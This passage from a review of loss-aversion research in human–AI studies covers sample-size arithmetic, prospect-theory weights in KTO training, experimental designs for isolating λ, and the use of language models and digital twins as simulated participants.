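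### How many people to recruit

For an experiment that compares the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the expected difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. This sample size gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. An effect of 0.4 requires 100 people per group and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600, so an effect a quarter of the size requires 16 times as many people.

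A researcher's assumption about λ can determine whether an experiment is practical. Suppose she expects the effect of loss framing on reliance on an AI to be proportional to λ − 1, and to equal 0.4 standard deviations when λ is 2.25. The last estimate below would make the experiment impractical.

| Assumed λ | Expected effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.40 | 100 |
| 1.955 | 0.31 | About 170 |
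| 1.31 | 0.10 | About 1,600 |
| 1.07 | 0.02 | About 32,000 |

With 100 people per group, the researcher has only about an 11% chance of a significant result if λ is really 1.31. Loss framing had an average effect of only 0.02 in Ferraro and Tracy's field experiments, so an effect as small as the one in the bottom row is plausible.

Testing each person both with and without the AI can reduce the number of people needed. Chupak and colleagues calculate that 400 people are enough to detect a change in accuracy of 1.9 percentage points between the two conditions, or about 0.14 standard deviations of the individual changes. But each person faces only one penalty, so a comparison of two penalties has about 133 people in each group and can reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 standard deviations or more.

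### What the fitted model leaves out

A researcher might fit a model that gives failures a weight of λ and interpret a λ above 1 as the reason people avoided the AI. But if the model has no term for general caution, the estimated λ will include that caution, as it does with ordinary bets. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found signs of such caution in two experiments. Participants took longer to evaluate AI advice than human advice, and in one experiment they agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. In the fitted models, people required more evidence before either accepting or rejecting the AI's advice (a higher decision threshold), and this explained the results without a larger weight on losses.

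Measuring λ separately would help, but few studies in this area do it. Bizer and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' pooled estimate as background but did not measure λ in their own students. Vicente and Matute did not measure it either, and the public version of Chupak and colleagues' plan doesn't include a measurement. Haduong and Smith measured risk aversion with a standard list of gambles, but the gambles offer only gains, so they cannot identify λ. The resulting measure of risk aversion did not usefully predict reliance on the AI. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment on delegation, asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 1 to 10. This rating may be a useful control, but it also cannot distinguish loss aversion from risk aversion.

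### Prospect theory as a training method

Loss aversion has also influenced how developers train AI on human feedback. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It gives each answer a value based on prospect theory:

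v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))  for a good answer

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))  for a bad answer

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the model's current probability of giving the answer to its probability before this training. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the model's answers have shifted overall. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it levels off. Training increases v by making good answers more likely and bad answers less likely relative to the reference point. Once an answer is far from that point, changing its probability further adds little to v.

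The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers, so λ_U divided by λ_D corresponds roughly to λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite the human value of 2.25 but set both weights to 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. They recommend giving good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, equivalent to a λ of 0.67 to 1. If the training data contain ten bad answers for every good one, they would give each good answer 10 to 15 times the weight of each bad one.

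They also tested other weights on a model trained with equal numbers of good and bad answers. The table shows its scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Weight on bad answers / weight on good | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

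Equal weights produced the best scores on both tests, and a ratio close to the traditional human λ did much worse. The weights made little difference on tests of general knowledge and programming. Other parts of prospect theory were more useful. Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test in the table by about four points, and replacing the curve with a straight line reduced the reasoning score to 6.1. With the default weights, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

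This is evidence about training, not about the people who labelled the answers. The best weights for a mathematics test need not match how much a bad answer bothers a user. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a heavier weight on bad answers might suit tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding harm matters more than producing an excellent answer. The weights also depend on an answer's label, not on whether the answer is above or below the reference point. An answer labelled good keeps the weight λ_D even if training has made it less likely, which would be a loss under prospect theory.

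The paper also confuses loss aversion with risk aversion in its opening example, a choice between a sure $60 and a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and $60 otherwise. It attributes a preference for the sure $60 to loss aversion, but the gamble has no possible loss. Because the gamble always pays at least $60, nobody should prefer the sure amount.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapted KTO to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factual. According to *MR-Align*, KTO is robust when good examples outnumber bad ones, or the reverse, because it treats the two separately. This advantage in handling data would remain even if people were not loss averse.

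### A design that can isolate loss aversion

A researcher who wants to know whether loss aversion affects delegation should first remove the option to do nothing. Suppose participants have to choose between two settings of the same AI, with the same success rate. The cautious setting wins or loses $2, and the bold setting wins or loses $6. Someone who values money linearly should choose the bold setting when:

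6p − 6λ(1 − p) > 2p − 2λ(1 − p)

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is the same as before, but neither setting is the status quo option. Any fixed liking for AI, distrust of it or desire for control applies to both settings and cancels out. Curvature also cancels out if it is the same for gains and losses. In an ordinary choice between a human and an AI with equal stakes, λ cancels out instead.

The possible gains and losses should cover the same range, because wider gains can make people look more loss averse. The success rates should also be balanced, for example from 25% to 75%, so that someone who switches in the middle has a λ of 1. The rates should appear in random order, because participants might get used to choosing the cautious setting if they rose steadily from 25%.

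Some participants should make the same choices about a wheel of fortune with the same chances of winning. If people require a 60% success rate from both the AI and the wheel, their caution is not specific to AI. If they require 60% from the AI but only 52% from the wheel, loss aversion for money cannot explain the gap. Before interpreting the gap as distrust, the researcher should check whether participants believed the stated success rate, ideally by asking them and paying for accurate answers.

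Researchers should estimate each participant's λ from a separate set of mixed gambles for similar sums, again with symmetric amounts in random order. They can then test whether people with a higher λ require a higher success rate. If they don't, an average required rate above 50% is weak evidence for loss aversion. Individual estimates of λ are noisy, so this test needs many participants and several gambles for each.

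Finally, researchers should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* based its sample size on a smallest effect of interest, a 5% change in the probability of preferring AI advice to a human expert's, from a baseline of 60%. Its 658 participants each judged several dilemmas. With only one choice per person, detecting a change of five percentage points would take roughly 1,500 people per group.

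A range of negligible effects also helps researchers interpret a null result. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) tested whether people treated an AI differently when it was described as acting on someone's behalf. Effects within 0.20 standard deviations of zero, or £0.071 per round, counted as negligible. The estimated effect was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −£0.084 to £0.069, so the experiment could not rule out an effect large enough to matter. The conclusion also depended on which standard deviation was used to set the range, so researchers should choose that in advance too.

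If the true effect is zero, a two-group experiment needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,700 per group for effects larger than 0.1. For the choice between cautious and bold settings, researchers could define the range of negligible effects in terms of λ. A researcher who considers any λ between 0.91 and 1.1 close enough to neutral would test whether the average threshold is between about 48% and 52%.

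## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

An experiment that needs 1,600 people per group is expensive, so some researchers first try out their designs on simulated participants, which are language models prompted to answer in place of people. According to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), simulated answers are quick and cheap, models don't get tired, and researchers can use them to study scenarios that might harm real people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) suggests using simulated pilots to find out which materials are worth testing on people. Many companies already sell simulated answers for customer research.

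Loss aversion is hard to study with this method because language models learn from decades of papers and textbooks that present the effect as fact, often using the same coin flips that a researcher would use to measure it. If a simulated participant refuses to risk $10 to win $11 on a coin flip, the refusal may reflect how people choose or only what researchers have written about how people choose. The same texts often describe loss aversion as a bias, which could instead lead a model to choose whichever option pays more on average.

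### Human behaviour described in the prompt

In *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih tested how descriptions of human behaviour change a model's choices. They ran 100 separate sessions each of GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B in every condition.

The first two studies used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In the second, the prompt gave examples of choices people had made, such as taking 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Those choices don't show a preference for Tenits, because 28 is more than 26. Both models still became more likely to take a sure payment when it was in Tenits, and GPT-4o interpreted the choices as a preference for Tenits in every session.

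The third study concerned loss aversion. Each prompt described an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse six coin flips, all with a $6 prize and with losses from $2 to $7. In one version, the people were loss averse, and 75% of them refused the even bet to win or lose $6. In the other, they were gain seeking, and 65% accepted it. The prompt gave the number of people as either 43 or 10,583. The model then answered the same six questions for itself, with these average values of λ:

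| Behaviour described | People described | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averse | 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss averse | 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain seeking | 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain seeking | 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Qwen appears to have simply copied the majority's answers. A participant who gave the majority's answer to every question would have a λ of 1.75 in the loss-averse version (counting an even split at $3 as acceptance) and 0.93 in the gain-seeking one. GPT-4o's answers shifted in the same direction, but less.

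Yechiam and Tarabeih seem too harsh in regarding the indifference to sample size as a failure of statistical reasoning, at least for the even bet. If 75% of 43 people refuse it, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 88%, so even the small sample is good evidence that most people would refuse. In practice, a researcher who describes an earlier finding in the prompt risks getting it back as data. When GPT-4o answered all six questions together in a follow-up, the described behaviour affected its answers only on the even bet, where copying people cost nothing on average.

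### Papers that report loss aversion

The fourth study used real research instead of the invented experiment. The models received the title and abstract of one of three meta-analyses, or no text, before answering nine questions about coin flips. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no text, 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif, which reports no significant loss aversion. Qwen's λ was 1.17 after the Brown abstract and 1.05 after the Yechiam and Zeif abstract. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets after the Yechiam and Zeif abstract as after the Brown abstract, while Qwen accepted only 9% more.

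When Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the full papers, the gap was smaller but remained, with a λ of 1.52 after Brown and colleagues' paper and 1.08 after Yechiam and Zeif's. They conclude that scientific papers about a bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies in language models.

The prompt weakens that conclusion. It told the models to answer "using only the information provided below", so a model that refused bets after an abstract about strong loss aversion was arguably following instructions. The study is good evidence that a paper in the prompt can change λ, but not that papers in the training data do. GPT-4o's training data very probably included much of the literature on loss aversion, yet its λ was close to 1 until a paper was added to the prompt, which suggests that the training data did not have this effect.

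### Newer models

GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 were several generations old by late 2026. Most estimates for later models are also close to 1.

The largest set of estimates comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, for which Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg tested nine chat models in June 2026. Each model completed 30 runs of 90 choices between a 50–50 gamble and a sure amount, with up to £12 at stake. Seven of the nine had a λ between 1.03 and 1.19, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 (both 1.08) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.19). The other two were GPT-4o mini (0.88) and Llama 4 Maverick (1.59), but neither estimate is very reliable, because GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that paid less on average than the sure amount, and Llama 4 Maverick's choices fitted prospect theory very poorly.

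The models also rated how each gain or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When they rated one outcome at a time, almost all of them rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. People doing the same task rate the two about equally. When Marks and Vollberg had GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rate all the outcomes in a single prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the money, and gains were no longer rated as more intense than losses. A researcher could therefore find a large difference between gains and losses, or none, in the same model by changing how many outcomes it rated in each prompt.

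How the questions are grouped can also affect choices. In the main test, each bet came in a separate prompt, so the other bets could not influence the answer as they do with people. When Kimi K2.5 saw all the bets together, its λ rose from 1.07 to 1.28. The gains in these bets were usually larger than the losses, so a rise is consistent with the experiments on ranges. But λ for GPT-5 nano barely changed, and a rise in one model is not enough to establish that the range was responsible.

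Some models answered too consistently for λ to be measured. In a second task, about buying shares, GPT-5 nano almost always bought when the average payoff was positive and never bought when the possible gain equalled the possible loss. Any λ slightly above 1 would produce that pattern. Thirty runs of such a model are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people, some of whom would have a λ of 0.5 and others a λ of 3.

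Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, compared four OpenAI models with 747 people who had done the same gambling task. Loss aversion (λ) fell from one generation of models to the next. GPT-3.5 was more loss averse than people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss averse, and GPT-4.1 was less loss averse, with a λ below 1. They call this development distinctly non-human. However, the instructions were to maximize total points, which requires counting a point lost the same as a point gained, so the later models may just have followed the instructions better.

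*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

Evidence on the most recent models is better for risk aversion than for λ. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, close to the average payoff of 10. The gamble had no possible loss, so these results don't measure λ. They suggest that many newer models calculate the average payoff and choose accordingly, though Claude Opus 5, the main exception, remained more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 also gave almost identical answers every time, which again leaves little variation to study.

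That pattern may depend on letting the model calculate before it answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token (usually a word or part of one). All twelve were risk averse, and changing an option's place in the list could change how much a model favoured it. The investments differed in the average and spread of their returns, so this test could not measure λ either.

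### When 2.25 becomes the test of realism

Whether a λ near 1 makes a model a poor stand-in for people depends on people's own λ. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, take 2.25 as the human value, with an acceptable range of 2.00 to 2.50. Their project also goes by the title *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, the paper mentioned earlier that misstates the size of the 1992 sample. Yee and Koh cite the 1990 mug experiments, which measured prices and yield a λ only under further assumptions. They also say they used meta-analyses where available, but of the pooled averages compared earlier, only Brown and colleagues' 2.40 for group means falls between 2.00 and 2.50.

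Yee and Koh gave four models a series of personality profiles and asked whether they would accept coin flips that could lose $100. The baseline profile described an analytical investor who decides by expected value. Yee and Koh report that with this profile the models were less loss averse than people. They call this a "rationality bias", although they had prompted the models to choose rationally. When the profile instead described an investor who wants to protect capital and finds losses particularly painful, λ for GPT-4o mini rose from 1.12 to 3.00. Yee and Koh rate this as strong validation, but 3.00 is 33% above the benchmark and their own rule requires a result within 20% of it.

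The benchmark largely determines which models look human. The table shows how far each model's baseline λ is from four possible human values.

| Model (baseline λ) | 2.25 | 1.955 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (1.18) | −48% | −40% | −10% | +10% |
| GPT-4o mini (1.12) | −50% | −43% | −15% | +5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (1.46) | −35% | −25% | +11% | +36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.90) | −16% | −3% | +45% | +78% |

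Under the 20% rule, only Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as realistic if the human λ is 2.25, but only the other three models do if it is 1.31. A researcher who accepted 2.25 would adjust those three to refuse more bets, which might make them behave less like real people.

Adjusting models in this way would also make the benchmark hard to correct. If simulated participants count as realistic only when their λ is between 2.00 and 2.50, studies that use them will keep producing a λ in that range. Published results could then enter the training data of later models and look like independent support for the range. A safer benchmark is the responses of people who did the same task for the same stakes, as in the comparison with 747 people.

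### Predicting individual people

A more ambitious approach is to simulate particular people with digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to many questions and predicts how that person would answer new ones. Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for this purpose by asking 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions over four surveys in early 2025. The sample was representative by age, sex and ethnicity.

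Four of the questions measured loss aversion. The mean λ was 0.96 and the median was 0.89, both far below the classic estimate of 2.25. The typical participant was therefore slightly loss tolerant, which fits Chapman and colleagues' finding that around half of Americans are loss tolerant. Individual values ranged from 0.06 to 6.35, so there was plenty of variation for a twin to predict.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether digital twins, language models given a person's survey answers, can predict that person's loss aversion. In the standard version, the answers given to the twin include those to the loss aversion questions, so it could get them right by copying. A fair test would leave out those four answers, have each twin predict them and compare the resulting loss aversion coefficient (λ) with the person's own. Researchers would also need to know how consistently people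 answer these questions, but the final survey, which repeated other experiments, did not repeat the measure of loss aversion.

The twins' record on other questions is mixed. Toubia and colleagues found that they predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when people answered the same questions twice. Random guessing scored 59.2%, so the twins covered a little over half the distance between guessing and a person's own consistency. As a group, they reproduced the effect of gain and loss wording and the gap between what people ask for to sell an item and what they would pay to buy it, but these experiments are famous and the training data may well cover them. In another task, an arbitrary number was meant to distort guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer.

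Peng and colleagues avoided some of this overlap by running 19 new studies with people from the same dataset. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. Twins given the full set of answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, although their answers correlated somewhat better with people's. The twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people. They also found that twins were too rational, which is a serious flaw if twins are to replace people in research on bias.

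Digital twins would not be a substitute for people even if their average answer were accurate. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that simulated answers could match the human average perfectly even if they were shuffled among the twins. In their re-analysis of 12 experiments from the dataset, twins could reproduce average effects but were little use for identifying which people differed from the average.

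Twins can still reduce the number of people a study needs if researchers use real answers to correct the twins' errors. In the best case, with unlimited twins and a correlation of r between their answers and people's, the number needed to estimate an average with the same precision falls to:

people needed = (1 − r²) × people needed without twins

With a correlation of 0.20, a study that needed 100 people would still need 96. With a correlation of 0.70, it would need 51.

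Researchers running experiments on AI often need to know which people are loss averse, not just how many. If a set of digital twins matched the mean λ of 0.96 but assigned the high values to the wrong people, researchers could not use them to test whether loss-averse people demand a higher success rate before they delegate to an AI.
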